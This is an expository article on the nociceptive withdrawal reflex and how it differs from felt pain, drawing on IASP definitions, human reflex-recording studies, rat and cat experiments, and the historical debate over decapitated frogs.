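# Withdrawal Reflexes as Protection Without Felt Pain

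## Nociception, pain and the withdrawal reflex

A person with a complete spinal cord injury at chest level cannot feel a pinprick on the sole of the foot, but the leg may still bend at the hip, knee and ankle and pull the foot away. The person does not feel the movement either, and has to look down to know it happened. In 1875 The Spectator, a British weekly, described how the legs of a man with a fractured spinal cord draw back when someone irritates his feet, even if a screen keeps him from seeing them. According to *Reflex Conditions in Gross Injuries of the Spinal Cord* (1918), a summary of work by the neurologists Henry Head and George Riddoch, scratching the sole can set off a bending spasm in patients with a completely divided cord.

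Physiologists call this movement the withdrawal reflex, or flexion reflex. It moves a body part automatically away from a noxious stimulus, meaning one that damages tissue or would do so if it continued. The spinal cord organises the reflex and can do so without the brain. The injured person shows that the movement does not require pain. In an uninjured person the two usually occur together, so it is easy to assume that pain causes the movement. It is harder to establish how well the reflex protects someone who feels nothing, and what feeling pain adds. Answering these questions requires distinguishing nociception from pain, which everyday speech does not do.

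### Two definitions

The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP), the field's main professional body, defines nociception in its list of standard terms, *Pain Terms* (2011), as "the neural process of encoding noxious stimuli", where encoding means turning a stimulus into nerve impulses. This process may cause a rise in blood pressure, a withdrawal reflex or more complex defensive behaviour, and a note adds that "pain sensation is not necessarily implied".

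In 2020, the IASP redefined pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience associated with, or resembling that associated with ..." (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020, *The Revised IASP definition of pain*). According to one of the six accompanying notes, "Pain and nociception are different phenomena", and pain cannot be inferred from activity in sensory neurons alone. Nociception is a process in the nerves that can occur whether or not the person or animal feels anything.

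Nociception and pain can each occur without the other. *Nociception versus Pain*, a teaching page from the University of California, San Francisco, gives an example of each case. A patient under general anaesthesia may respond to the surgeon's knife with a faster heartbeat and higher blood pressure, which is nociception without pain. A patient with a certain kind of nerve pain after a stroke hurts although no noxious stimulus is acting on the body. Coughing is a more everyday example of nociception without pain, since nociceptors drive it but it does not usually hurt.

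Authors differ on how far up the nervous system nociception extends. The UCSF page places its circuitry mainly in the spinal cord. Others use the word only for the response of peripheral nerves, while the National Academies' *Mechanisms of Pain*, a chapter in a handbook on laboratory animals, also includes processing in the brainstem and thalamus. The broad usage is more convenient here, so nociception will mean the detection and processing of damaging or potentially damaging stimuli anywhere in the nervous system.

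The main change in 2020 concerned people and animals that cannot speak. The 1979 definition included pain "described in terms of such damage", and critics objected that this favoured verbal reports over other evidence. The philosopher Peter Singer, with Adam Shriver and Nicholas Shea, made this objection in a February 2019 letter to the IASP task force, arguing that the old wording confused being in pain with how others can tell. The final text drops the phrase about description, and another note says that a human or animal unable to communicate may still be in pain.

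In research on reflexes, a patient with a spinal injury can report that a pinprick caused no sensation, but a dog cannot, so the researcher has to reason from its anatomy and behaviour. Under IASP's notes, the researcher cannot treat the dog's inability to report pain as evidence that it feels none, or activity in its nerves as evidence that it is in pain.

Cohen, Weisman and Quintner object to the new definition. In *Paradoxes weaken the International Association for the Study of Pain definition*, they argue that it requires a link between pain and tissue damage and then permits exceptions. They are concerned with people who are in pain without any damage that a doctor can find. Their objection does not affect the distinction between pain and nociception, and they would prefer to tie the definition to nociception instead of tissue damage.

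Charles Sherrington, the English physiologist who did much of the founding work on spinal reflexes, introduced the word "nociceptive" in the early 1900s. *Methods Used to Evaluate Pain Behaviors in Rodents* credits him with coining "nociception" to distinguish the body's response to harmful stimuli from the sensation of pain. According to the review *Alcohol use and the pain system*, he wanted to account for the skin's "special sense of its own injury" and for why a dog with a severed spinal cord still pulls its foot away. He avoided the obvious name "pain-nerves" because he could not show that a purely spinal reaction involved any sensation. He noticed that heat, pressure, chemicals and electric current have little in common as stimuli except that all of them can threaten damage, so he named the nerves after the harm, from the Latin *nocere*, "to harm".

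### From the skin to the muscle and the brain

Nociception begins with nociceptors, the sensory nerve cells that respond to noxious stimuli. Each has a cell body close to the spinal cord, a long branch ending in the skin or another tissue, and another that enters the cord. Proteins in the membrane of the outer ending convert the stimulus into electrical impulses. One of them, TRPV1, responds to damaging heat, to the acidity of inflamed tissue and to capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies hot.

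Two kinds of nerve fibre carry these impulses. A-delta fibres have a thin coat of myelin, a fatty insulation that speeds conduction, and probably account for the sharp first pain after a pinprick. C fibres have no myelin and conduct slowly, and the pain that depends on them is duller and more diffuse. People often call both kinds "pain fibres", but the National Academies chapter rejects the label for C fibres because some A-delta and C fibres are not nociceptors.

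Both kinds end in the dorsal horn, the region at the back of the spinal cord's grey matter that receives signals from the skin. From here the signal can take two routes. On the first, it passes to interneurons, which link other nerve cells, and then to motor neurons, which make muscles contract. This withdrawal pathway contains at least two interneurons in a row, according to *Central Pattern Generator for Locomotion*, a review of the circuits for walking. In the reflex described in *Flexion Reflex Pathways* (Purves, Augustine and Fitzpatrick, 2001), the muscles that bend the leg contract, those that straighten it relax, and the opposite happens in the other leg so that it can take the body's weight.

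The second route leads to the brain. Output neurons in the dorsal horn send long fibres up the cord to the brainstem and to the thalamus, which lies deep in the brain and relays signals to its outer layer, the cerebral cortex. Some signals take a more direct path to the amygdala, part of the brain's emotional circuits. A complete cord injury interrupts this second route but leaves the first in place below the injury, which is why a foot can withdraw from a stimulus the person does not feel. The National Academies chapter says only that pain in response to a stimulus below the cut is "unlikely".

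In uninjured people too, the movement does not have to wait for a signal to reach the cortex and come back, because the two routes separate in the dorsal horn. Pain may follow the withdrawal and may shape what the person does next, but it does not have to come first.

However, fibres running down from the brain adjust how readily the spinal circuits respond, and mostly they inhibit them. Purves and colleagues note that the reflex normally requires a noxious stimulus, but that after damage to these descending pathways, merely squeezing a limb can sometimes produce it. A withdrawal reflex below a spinal injury therefore lacks its usual inhibition, and may be stronger or less selective than in an intact body.

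### Where it hurts and how bad it feels

Pain has a sensory side, the location and intensity of the stimulus, and an emotional side, its unpleasantness. People in pain generally do not tell the two apart, as *Towards harmonizing the concepts and definitions of pain* notes in its discussion of the IASP definition. Brain imaging gives some reason to separate them. Activity in the somatosensory cortex, which maps the surface of the body, best tracks location and intensity. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex and the insula, two regions deeper in the brain, better tracks unpleasantness. This evidence comes mostly from studies of humans, who can describe what they feel. Activity in these regions does not by itself show that pain is present, because conditions that are clearly not painful can also activate them.

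According to IASP's 1979 note on its definition of pain, an experience that resembles pain, such as pricking, but is not unpleasant should not be called pain. The 2020 notes leave out that sentence, but the definition still requires an unpleasant experience. The task force tried "aversive" in its 2019 draft, thinking the word suited animals better, then went back to "unpleasant". On this definition, someone who could point to a pinprick and rate its strength without minding it would have a sensation but not pain. "Felt pain" refers to the unpleasant experience, so evidence that an animal can locate a stimulus is not by itself evidence of felt pain.

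### Three layers of protection

Withdrawal is only the first way an animal limits damage to its body. It deals with a stimulus that is acting now, takes a fraction of a second, and can end once the limb is clear. It resembles what engineers call a shield, a layer that blocks or replaces an agent's action when the action breaks a fixed safety rule. Connections already present in the spinal cord likewise let a strong noxious stimulus displace the movement a leg was making, without any need for a prior feeling or decision.

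A reflex of this kind does nothing for a burn that has already happened. The second layer is protective behaviour after injury, which includes licking, guarding, resting or sparing the damaged part once the stimulus has gone. This behaviour has to last for hours or days, and it depends partly on sensitization, a lasting increase in the response to stimuli after strong stimulation or injury. At the wound, inflammation releases substances that make nociceptors easier to excite, and "silent" nociceptors, which barely respond in healthy tissue, become active. Neurons in the spinal cord and brain also respond more strongly to the signals that reach them, so the skin around the wound becomes tender too. A light touch may then make an animal flinch. Flinching gives some protection against reinjury, but it is not the same as resting a limb or tending a wound.

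The third layer is learned avoidance, which means staying away from a place, object or action because of earlier harm. It works before contact and can protect against dangers for which no reflex has evolved, such as a particular hot stove. It also requires more of the nervous system, which has to connect the harm with whatever came before it and use that connection later.

Researchers have relied on a rough version of this division when choosing how to test animals. In a reflex test, such as warming a rat's tail until it flicks away, the animal ends the stimulus by moving, and the National Academies chapter treats the result as a measure of nociception. In an operant test, the animal has to do something arbitrary, such as press a bar, to escape the stimulus. The chapter counts operant tests as evidence about pain as well, because such behaviour presumably involves the brain above the spinal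 cord. Much of the argument depends on that presumption, and even if it is correct, a nervous system might change its response to a damage signal that the animal never feels as unpleasant. Learning driven by a damage signal is therefore distinct from both a fixed reflex and felt pain, and an animal's avoidance of a place does not show that it suffered there.

### Spinal, decerebrate and decorticate animals

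Much of what physiologists know about protection without feeling comes from animals in which a surgeon has disconnected part of the nervous system. The three standard operations differ greatly in how much of it they leave connected.

| Animal | What the surgeon does | What can still process signals from the hind legs |
|---|---|---|
| Spinal | Cuts across the spinal cord | The cord below the cut |
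| Decerebrate | Cuts through the brainstem at the midbrain, or removes everything above it | The spinal cord and the brainstem below the cut |
| Decorticate | Removes the cerebral cortex, or cuts its connections with the thalamus | The spinal cord, the brainstem, the thalamus and other deep structures |

A spinal animal still has an intact brain and can feel with the parts of its body above the cut. Only the region below the cut works without the brain. The National Academies chapter also considers whether a signal might bypass the cut by another route, such as a hormone in the blood, and finds no evidence that this can produce pain.

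In a decerebrate animal, the forebrain has been removed or no longer receives nervous input from the body, and the chapter describes the animal as permanently unconscious. Decerebration also stops higher parts of the brain from inhibiting the spinal cord, so the animal's reflexes to noxious stimuli are stronger than an intact animal's. A vigorous response after decerebration therefore does not show how strongly an intact animal would respond, much less that the decerebrate animal feels pain.

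Decorticate animals are the hardest of the three to interpret. The American Veterinary Medical Association's 2007 guidelines on euthanasia state that pain requires a working cerebral cortex and the structures beneath it, which would rule out pain in decorticate as well as decerebrate animals. Other researchers have suggested that some pain processing can occur in the thalamus, which decorticate animals still have. Because of this possibility, the National Academies chapter requires general anaesthesia for studies of decorticate animals. A protective movement in such an animal is good evidence that the movement does not need the cortex, but much weaker evidence that the animal felt nothing.

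## Recordings of the reflex in intact people and animals

Researchers can record the withdrawal reflex in a volunteer with an intact nervous system and then ask how much the stimulus hurt. They can also film rats as they stand, rear or walk, which gives some idea of how the reflex fits in with what else the body is doing. Both methods record the reflex in its normal state, with the brain still connected to the spinal cord.

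### The circuit

The withdrawal pathway contains excitatory interneurons, which make the next cell more likely to fire, and inhibitory interneurons, which make it less likely. The interneurons leading to the muscles that bend the leg (the flexors) are excitatory. According to *Central Pattern Generator for Locomotion*, the signal to the muscles that straighten the same leg (the extensors) passes through one excitatory and one inhibitory interneuron, which is why these muscles relax.

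A strong enough stimulus also triggers the reverse response in the opposite leg, called the crossed-extension reflex. Other interneurons carry the signal across the spinal cord, where two excitatory interneurons in series activate the extensors and a pair with one inhibitory interneuron inhibits the flexors. The description of this pattern dates back to Sherrington, although *Integration of bilateral nociceptive inputs tunes spinal and cerebral responses* mentions that he found some exceptions.

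### A worked example of the timing

Most of the delay between stimulus and movement is the time signals take to travel along the nerves. *Somatotopic Representation of Second Pain in the Primary Somatosensory Cortex* reports speeds of about 15 metres per second for A-delta fibres and about 1 metre per second for C fibres. Motor fibres are thick and fast, so 50 metres per second is a reasonable assumption for them. We can estimate the delay by also assuming 1 metre from the sole to the lower spinal cord, 0.7 metres from the cord back to the muscle at the front of the shin, and 3 milliseconds (ms) for the interneurons.

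| Stage | Distance | Speed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-delta fibre, sole to cord | 1 m | 15 m/s | 67 ms |
| Interneurons in the cord | | | 3 ms |
| Motor fibre, cord to shin | 0.7 m | 50 m/s | 14 ms |
| **Whole reflex** | | | **84 ms** |
| C fibre, sole to cord only | 1 m | 1 m/s | 1,000 ms |

The leg muscle is active for at least nine-tenths of a second before the C-fibre signal starts up the cord towards the brain.

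The speeds are uncertain, but not by enough to change this. *Eliciting the rubber hand illusion* gives a range of 0.5 to 1.5 metres per second for C fibres, so the slow signal would take between two-thirds of a second and two seconds to reach the cord. *Selective nociceptor activation in volunteers by infrared diode laser* describes measuring the speed by heating the skin at the hand and then at the elbow, 30 centimetres apart, and comparing when the brain responds. The response to the hand came 218 ms later, which gives a speed of 1.38 metres per second, though only two volunteers had recordings clean enough to use. For A-delta fibres, the review *Pain-related evoked potentials with concentric surface electrodes in patients and healthy subjects* collects averages between about 8 and 13 metres per second. At those speeds the reflex in the example would take between 93 and 145 ms.

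The slow, burning second pain from a foot therefore comes much too late to start the withdrawal. First pain comes closer to the start of the withdrawal, because A-delta fibres carry its signal as well as the one for the reflex, and from the cord it only has to travel on to the brain. When a laser heats the back of the hand, an early response over the cortex peaks at about 160 ms and the largest one between 200 and 350 ms. About 40 ms of that is the time the heat takes to activate the nerve endings, but a signal from the foot also has further to travel. The leg muscle probably starts to contract before the cortex has responded much, perhaps by a tenth of a second, though no brain wave shows exactly when the pain begins.

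### Recording the reflex in people

Researchers usually stimulate a nerve at the ankle and record from a muscle at the back of the thigh that bends the knee, or stimulate the sole of the foot and record from the tibialis anterior, the shin muscle that pulls the foot up. The second method evokes the reflex more readily. Both use electromyography, in which electrodes on the skin over the muscle detect the electrical activity of the contracting fibres.

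The stimulus is nearly always an electric shock. Henrich (2022) explains why in *Spinal temporal and spatial integration of multiple nociceptive input*, a doctoral thesis from Aalborg University in Denmark. Heat and pressure take an uncertain time to activate the nerve endings, and applying them repeatedly to the same patch of skin injures it. A shock bypasses the endings and excites the fibres directly, so the researcher knows exactly when the signal starts. However, the stimulus is artificial and excites several kinds of fibre at once.

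Ydrefors, Karlsson and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Nociceptive Withdrawal Reflex Measurements Reveal Normal Reflex Thresholds*, describe a typical way to find the reflex threshold, the weakest current that produces the reflex. They gave bursts of five short pulses at irregular intervals of 8 to 12 seconds, because the reflex fades when the shocks come regularly. A computer raised the current until the shin muscle responded, lowered it until the response disappeared, and repeated this in smaller steps until it had three successful responses to average. A response counted only if the muscle's peak activity 90 to 150 ms after the shock was at least 12 standard deviations above its resting activity.

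The lower limit of 90 ms comes from a view about which nerve fibres trigger the reflex. Many recordings show two bursts of muscle activity separated by a silent gap. Physiologists have traditionally attributed the first burst to A-beta fibres, which are thickly insulated, very fast and mostly carry touch, and the second to A-delta fibres. On that view only the second burst is nociceptive, so researchers commonly discard the first.

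### Do very fast fibres carry part of the reflex?

The traditional view became harder to defend when researchers found nociceptors in human skin that conduct at A-beta speeds. In *Experimental nerve block study on painful withdrawal reflex responses in humans*, Thorell, Mahns and colleagues (2024) tested whether such fibres contribute to the reflex. They put two fine needle electrodes 5 millimetres apart just under the skin of the sole and recorded from the shin muscle. Twenty-two of the 25 healthy volunteers completed the experiment.

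Before the block, participants first noticed the current at a median of 0.5 milliamps (mA), felt pain at 2.0 mA and showed the reflex at 13.5 mA. Thorell and colleagues recorded 198 reflexes, which began between 65 and 137 ms after the shock. The average was 91 ms, close to the 84 ms of the worked example. None had two bursts. Eighty began before the 90 ms cut-off, and participants found the shocks that evoked them just as painful as those that evoked the later ones.

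The researchers then inflated a pressure cuff around the ankle for up to an hour. A cuff that tight cuts off the nerves' blood supply, and the thickest fibres fail first, then the thinner insulated ones, and finally the C fibres. The team waited until participants could no longer tell whether a tuning fork on the sole was vibrating, which showed that the A-beta fibres had failed, but could still feel cooling, which depends on A-delta fibres. The cuff sat below the shin muscle, so the nerves supplying that muscle kept working.

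The reflex disappeared in every participant and did not return when the researchers doubled the current or made the pulses five times as long. Pain did not always disappear. At the weak current that had only just hurt before the block, 14 people now felt no pain, 4 felt less and 4 felt more. At the stronger current that had produced the reflex, the median pain rating fell from 2.8 to 1.8 out of 10, which was not statistically significant. A shock could still hurt without moving the leg, the reverse of what happens below a complete spinal cord injury. To check that discomfort from the cuff was not responsible, the researchers put it on the other leg in five people, and neither the reflex nor the pain changed.

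It is less clear that the reflex depended on fast nociceptors. The block also weakened the A-delta fibres, since participants noticed cooling only when their skin reached about 22°C, compared with about 29°C beforehand. The reflex needs many impulses to arrive close together (a single pulse does not produce it), so losing part of the A-delta signal might be enough to abolish it. However, the reflex also disappeared in five participants whose threshold for noticing cooling had shifted by only 1 to 3°C. But the cuff silences A-beta touch fibres along with any A-beta nociceptors, so the experiment cannot show which of the two the reflex needs. Thorell and colleagues write only of a "possible involvement" of A-beta fibres.

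Latency does not show which fibres carry the signal either, because the estimated speed depends on which pulse the latency is counted from. Researchers count from the first of the five pulses, and the earliest reflex comes at 65 ms. With the distances assumed above, subtracting 17 ms for the interneurons and the motor fibre leaves 48 ms for the signal to reach the cord. That is about 21 metres per second, within the 5 to 30 that Henrich gives for A-delta fibres. But the last pulse comes 20 ms after the first, and counting from it gives about 36 metres per second, which is too fast for A-delta fibres.

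Thorell and colleagues also conclude from the thresholds that the reflex did not occur before participants felt pain. Pain did appear at a much lower current than the reflex, but this does not establish which came first after a single shock. Participants took about 259 ms to press a button when they felt pain, longer than any reflex took, though that includes the time needed to move a finger.

### A patch of skin for each muscle

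As Henrich recounts, Jens Schouenborg and J. Kalliomäki found in 1990 that a noxious stimulus to a rat's skin made only those muscles contract that would move the stimulated skin away. Each muscle responded to stimuli within its own patch of skin, called its receptive field, and neighbouring fields overlapped. Older accounts instead treat withdrawal as one movement, in which a noxious stimulus anywhere on the leg bends every joint.

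*Functional organization of spinal nociceptive pathways* (Weng, 1996), a Lund University thesis, describes the match between skin and muscle as a mirror image. When a muscle in a standing rat's leg contracts, it takes more load off some parts of the paw than others, and it responds most strongly to stimulation of the parts it unloads most. Weng also found that noxious stimulation inhibited particular muscles when applied to areas of the sole that those muscles would have pushed towards the stimulus. Schouenborg's group calls each pathway, with its patch of skin and its one muscle or few cooperating muscles, a module.

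The idea of a general flexion reflex had come from cats, so Levinsson, Garwicz and Schouenborg (1999), in *Sensorimotor transformation in cat nociceptive withdrawal reflex system*, pinched the skin of anaesthetised cats and recorded from muscles in the front and back legs. The reflex was organised much as it is in rats, but some muscles responded more strongly than their rat counterparts and others more weakly, possibly because cats stand on their toes and rats on their soles.

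In people, a shock to the arch of the foot activates the tibialis anterior, which lifts the foot and turns the sole inward. A shock to the outer edge activates a muscle on the outside of the lower leg that turns the sole outward. In *Spinal spatial integration of nociception and its functional role*, Henrich, Frahm and Andersen (2020) tested the effect of shocking both areas at the same time. Two shocks 1.5 centimetres apart made the response of the tibialis anterior 91 per cent larger than one shock did. At 6 centimetres, with one electrode near the arch and the other near the outer edge, the response was 54 per cent larger. Turning the sole inward would no longer protect both places, and the researchers suggest that the spinal cord reduces that muscle's response in favour of others. Pain ratings tended to rise with the distance between the shocks, although no two distances differed reliably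 after correction for multiple comparisons.

The interneurons that seem to encode these patches lie in the deep part of the dorsal horn, grouped by muscle. Schouenborg's group stimulated the upper end of the spinal cord in rats to test whether the fibres of these cells run to the brain. No impulses travelled backwards into the cells, as they would have if the fibres reached that far. The cells that determine the movement are therefore probably not the ones that send the pain signal to the brain. A circuit inside the cord, tuned by experience early in life, can produce a movement suited to a given spot on the foot.

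### Posture can hold the reflex back

To protect an animal, a withdrawal reflex must move the right patch of skin without making the animal fall over. In *Identification of a novel spinal nociceptive-motor gate control for Aδ pain stimuli*, Blivis, Haspel and colleagues filmed awake, unrestrained rats with a high-speed camera. They pricked a hind paw with a pin, without breaking the skin, or heated it with a tenth-of-a-second laser pulse while the rat stood on all fours or reared up on its hind legs.

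| Posture | Full withdrawal after pinprick | Full withdrawal after laser |
|---|---|---|
| On four legs | 100% of 31 trials | 83% of 29 trials |
| On hind legs | 67% of 45 trials | 49% of 39 trials |

The rearing rats were also slower to react. After a pinprick, the first movement of any part of the body came at 47 ms in rats on four legs and 86 ms in rats on two. When the rearing rats did withdraw the paw, they usually did so only once their forepaws had come down or were about to touch the floor. A few that had steadied themselves with their forepaws against the wall of the box reacted about as fast as rats on four legs. Blivis and colleagues' simplest explanation is that the nervous system delays withdrawal until the animal is stable.

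When the animal stood on four legs, its head also began to turn towards the stimulated hind paw at almost the same time as the paw moved, about 52 ms after a pinprick. The other legs then shifted to carry its weight.

Blivis and colleagues gave some rats naloxone, which blocks the body's own opioids, to test whether these opioids caused the delay. Naloxone did not make the rearing rats withdraw more often. It shortened the delay after a pinprick from 86 to 55 ms, but not after the laser. The study had no control group injected with salt water, so the stress of an injection could have contributed. Opioids may therefore explain some of the slowing but not the missing withdrawals. The title calls the gate spinal, but the rats had intact brains, so the experiment does not show how much of the control comes from above the cord.

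Eckert and Riley (2013), in *The nociceptive withdrawal reflex does not adapt to joint position change*, found much less flexibility in the human arm. Ten adults received painful shocks to the index finger while the arm rested in five positions, with the elbow or shoulder more bent or more extended. Neither the timing nor the size of the muscle responses differed between positions. The direction of the pull at the wrist differed somewhat between the two extreme shoulder positions, and the pull was stronger with the elbow extended, which Eckert and Riley attributed to the mechanics of the arm. On separate days, the same people practised straightening or bending the arm 200 times in response to a mild, painless shock. Each kind of practice delayed the reflex by 6 to 8 ms in one muscle and otherwise changed little.

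The two experiments tested the reflex under different conditions, so this result need not contradict the rat results. A rat on its hind legs falls if it lifts a paw too soon. The volunteers sat with the arm supported and the wrist fixed to a force sensor, so their balance was never at risk. The shock always went to the same finger, and in the modular account the skin site determines which muscles respond, so a similar response in each position is not very surprising. Ten people are also too few to rule out modest differences. In the arm experiment, the reflex did not pick up a practised movement within about an hour, and Eckert and Riley suggest that a protective response might be safer if it is hard to change.

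In their recordings, opposing muscles such as the biceps and triceps contracted together, although the textbook circuit should have relaxed one of them. Electrodes over one muscle may have picked up activity from a neighbouring muscle, or the muscles may have been too inactive at rest for any inhibition to show.

### Signals from the brain

The best-known pathway by which the brain controls the reflex begins in the periaqueductal grey, a region of the midbrain. Its neurons connect to the lower brainstem, which sends fibres down to the dorsal horn. Some of the brainstem cells facilitate the transmission of noxious signals and others inhibit it. Electrical stimulation of the periaqueductal grey suppressed pain behaviour in rats and cats and relieved pain in people.

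These signals affect where the reflex can start as well as how strong it is. Henrich cites experiments in which researchers cut the spinal cord of rats. The reflex became easier to trigger, as it does in people after damage to the descending pathways. It could also start from the wrong places, because the muscles' receptive fields had spread to skin that those muscles do not withdraw. *Recovery of neuronal and network excitability after spinal cord injury* reports that in people, the usual early response disappears after an injury that abolishes voluntary movement, and a response that starts after 100 ms replaces it.

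In uninjured volunteers, a purely mental task can enlarge the reflex. Henrich gave people shocks to the foot while they did a version of the Stroop test, a demanding task in which the colour of a word conflicts with its meaning, and the reflex grew in both the shin and the thigh. Asking volunteers to concentrate on the shocks by naming which of two electrodes was active made no difference, perhaps because this task was too easy. Distraction may enlarge the reflex because people who are waiting for a shock hold it down, and stop doing so when their attention is elsewhere.

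Most studies find that distraction makes a stimulus hurt less. If that is true of Henrich's task, the task strengthens the reflex while reducing pain. Henrich did not collect pain ratings during the task, because rating a shock requires attending to it, so this conclusion depends on comparing different experiments.

### Reflex thresholds and pain ratings

Some researchers have hoped to use the reflex as an objective measure of pain because it needs no verbal report. Several early studies found that the current needed for the reflex was close to the current at which people began to feel pain, and some found a linear relationship between the two. The needle recordings of Thorell and colleagues show a much wider gap, with pain at 2.0 mA and the reflex at 13.5 mA. Needles and surface electrodes excite different mixtures of fibres, which may account for some of the disagreement.

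Ydrefors and colleagues compared 29 women with fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread chronic pain, with 21 women without it. The reflex threshold was nearly the same in the two groups, 14.4 mA in the patients and 14.7 mA in the others, but the patients rated the shocks as more painful, with a median of 7 out of 10 compared with 5. Ydrefors and colleagues conclude that the spinal cord processed the shocks normally and that the difference in ratings arose from how the brain evaluates the signal.

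Reflex threshold and pain rating were correlated in the patient group (0.46) but not in the other group (−0.10). Patients who needed more current to show a reflex gave higher ratings. If a sensitive spinal cord caused both an easily triggered reflex and strong pain, the patients with the lowest thresholds should have given the highest ratings. A simpler explanation is that people with high thresholds received stronger shocks before the test ended.

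The equal thresholds are not conclusive. Three earlier studies found lower thresholds in fibromyalgia, and another found higher ones. The comparison also leaves out 3 of the 32 patients tested and 8 of the 29 controls, because the procedure could not establish their thresholds. The software calculated the current on the assumption that the skin's electrical resistance was low, but it was high. The true thresholds are therefore uncertain, although resistance was similar in both groups. The time window began at 90 ms, so it could miss earlier responses, which made up two-fifths of those in the nerve-block study.

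Even with these reservations, the findings all indicate that the reflex and pain can each change without the other. The ankle cuff abolished the reflex but left most of the pain of a strong shock. Moving two shocks apart weakened the response of the shin muscle while pain tended to rise, and women with fibromyalgia had more pain with about the same reflex. Reflex and pain both start with signals from nociceptors, so they often rise together as the stimulus gets stronger. But Henrich concludes that the size of the reflex cannot stand in for the intensity of pain, particularly when the stimulus is complex.

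### Limits of recordings in conscious people

In the nerve-block study, participants rated 189 of the 198 reflexes as painful. Nobody rated two in a row as painless, and Thorell and colleagues suspect that the participants' attention had wandered during the other 9, so these may not be examples of withdrawal without pain. Recordings like these can show that the reflex and the pain rating vary separately, but not what the reflex would do in a person who felt nothing, because the volunteers nearly always feel something and their brains are adjusting the spinal circuits throughout.

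Researchers also discard muscle activity that begins later than about 150 ms after the shock, since it may be a startle or a deliberate movement. This is a sensible way to isolate the reflex, but any contribution of felt pain to the movement would most likely appear in the discarded activity.

These experiments also do not measure protection. A burst of five pulses ends after about 20 ms, long before the muscle responds, so the response shows that the circuit has worked but prevents no injury. The electrodes stay on the foot when it moves, and in the arm experiment the wrist could not move at all. Blivis and colleagues' rats could lift a paw away from a real pin, but they were awake and had intact brains, so their movements cannot show whether the reflex would protect an animal that felt nothing.

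## Animals with the brain removed or disconnected

Physiologists have tried to rule out feeling as a cause of protective behavior by cutting the nervous system at different levels and watching what the animal can still do. If they leave only the spinal cord, the part of the body below the cut can do little beyond withdrawing or wiping, and few people now think it feels anything. An animal that also keeps its brainstem can do much more, but it is harder to be sure that it feels nothing.

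### A frog with only a spinal cord

In 1853 the German physiologist Eduard Pflüger published experiments on decapitated frogs. Klein (2016), in *The Curious Case of the Decapitated Frog*, describes the best known of them. The experimenter hangs the frog from a hook and touches its thigh with paper dipped in acetic acid, and the frog wipes the acid away with one foot. The experimenter washes the frog, waits five minutes, cuts off the foot it used and applies the acid again. The frog then usually wipes with the other foot, or rubs its thigh against a surface if it can reach one. Later physiologists generally left the head on and destroyed the brain with a needle, a procedure called pithing.

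Robert Whytt and Marshall Hall had earlier explained the reflex with little appeal to the mind. In their account, a stimulus sends a signal into the spinal cord, and the cord sends one back out to the muscles. Hall took the frog's wiping as evidence for this. Pflüger thought the frog's behavior after the amputation was evidence against it. The frog found another way to the same end instead of waving its stump about, and he regarded that kind of choice as a sign of consciousness. He concluded that the spinal cord produces its own consciousness, which outlasts the loss of the head. According to Prochazka, Clarac and colleagues (2000), in *What do reflex and voluntary mean?*, he credited the cord with a "psychic power" that included elements of perception and logic.

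The philosopher and psychologist Rudolph Lotze soon objected that the frog's nervous system had learned these movements while the brain was still there, and that the cord went on producing them afterwards, much as a person might act out of habit. He thought the movements look purposeful because they are complex, but that a trained mechanism can be complex without feeling anything.

Lotze's explanation does not easily account for movements that a frog is unlikely to have practised. The English biologist Thomas Henry Huxley described one in 1870. If the experimenter lays a pithed frog on its back, holds one leg straight up and puts acid on it, the frog raises the other leg into the same unusual position and wipes at the acid. Lotze's idea survived. Without citing an experiment, the Harvard physiologist Walter Cannon told students in a 1911 laboratory textbook that such movements were probably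 automatic repetitions of ones the intact animal had developed.

In 1980, the physiologists Fukson, Berkinblit and Feldman reported that a spinal frog takes account of its foreleg's position when it wipes an irritant off that leg with a hind foot. This makes simple repetition even less plausible, because the frog does not have a single fixed movement for each spot on its skin. Spinal frogs can wipe almost any part of their body and legs. To do this, the spinal cord has to combine the location of the irritant on the skin with the position of the limbs, then produce muscle commands that bring the foot to the right place.

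A frog could still have acquired this general skill earlier in life, so the finding does not refute Lotze outright. It does not support Pflüger either, because a neural circuit can work out where a foot should go, much as modules in a rat's spinal cord match each muscle to the patch of skin it can protect. The frog's flexibility is evidence that its spinal cord can do more complex calculations than Hall supposed.

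If a reflex must be an identical response to an identical stimulus every time, the frog's wiping is not a reflex. The neurologist Kurt Goldstein concluded in 1939 that no known reflex met that standard. Prochazka and his four co-authors tried and failed to agree on definitions of "reflex" and "voluntary". Some of them tie voluntary movement to consciousness and to the ability to suppress the movement. Others treat all behaviour as an interaction between senses and muscles that differs only in complexity. Pflüger's inference assumes that a sufficiently flexible response must be conscious, and researchers in the second group have no reason to accept that.

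### The argument over a conscious spinal cord

Pflüger's most able defender in Britain was the critic and physiologist George Henry Lewes. He asked his opponents to name any behaviour they would accept as an outward sign of sensation and will, and was confident that he could demonstrate it in a pithed frog. If he succeeded, they would have to grant that the pithed frog had sensation and will. If they refused to accept any outward sign, they would have no grounds for attributing sensation and will to an intact frog or another person. Klein calls this the mechanist's dilemma.

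Lewes cut a frog's spinal cord about halfway down the back and left its brain intact. When he irritated the front of the body, the frog crawled with its front legs and dragged the hind ones. When he put acid on the hind legs, the rear half tried to crawl and the front legs lay still. He argued that if stillness in the hind legs proves they have lost voluntary movement, then stillness in the front legs should prove the same about them. He concluded that each segment of the cord has its own centre of will.

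In an 1874 address, Huxley accepted that the pithed frog's behaviour was purposive but denied that purposive behaviour was evidence of conscious control in any animal, including a healthy human. Lewes had expected people to find this conclusion intolerable. Huxley said that consciousness accompanies the workings of the body without driving them, as a steam whistle accompanies a locomotive.

Experiments on frogs with the brain removed or disconnected left open whether the spinal cord might have a consciousness that had no effect on behaviour. Huxley thought not, because people lose consciousness after serious injury to the front part of the brain, and humans and frogs are closely enough related that a frog's cord is probably like a human's. Lewes answered that breathing stops when the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem, is destroyed, yet nobody calls the medulla the sole organ of breathing,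 since breathing also takes lungs and blood. Losing the brain's consciousness also doesn't rule out a separate one in the cord. Huxley admitted that if someone held this view there was "no means of driving him from his position by logic". He added that nobody could prove the view either, and that in such a case we may treat something that never appears as if it did not exist.

In 1890 the American psychologist William James thought the two sides could go on like this indefinitely. One side could start from the spinal cord, which acts intelligently although it is unconscious, and conclude that the brain's intelligence may be just as mechanical. The other could start from the conscious brain and conclude, from the same continuity between brain and cord, that the cord is conscious too. Klein agrees with James and argues that no experiment ended the dispute. By the end of the century most physiologists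 had sided with Huxley because explaining movement as a chain from stimulus to response had led to much successful research.

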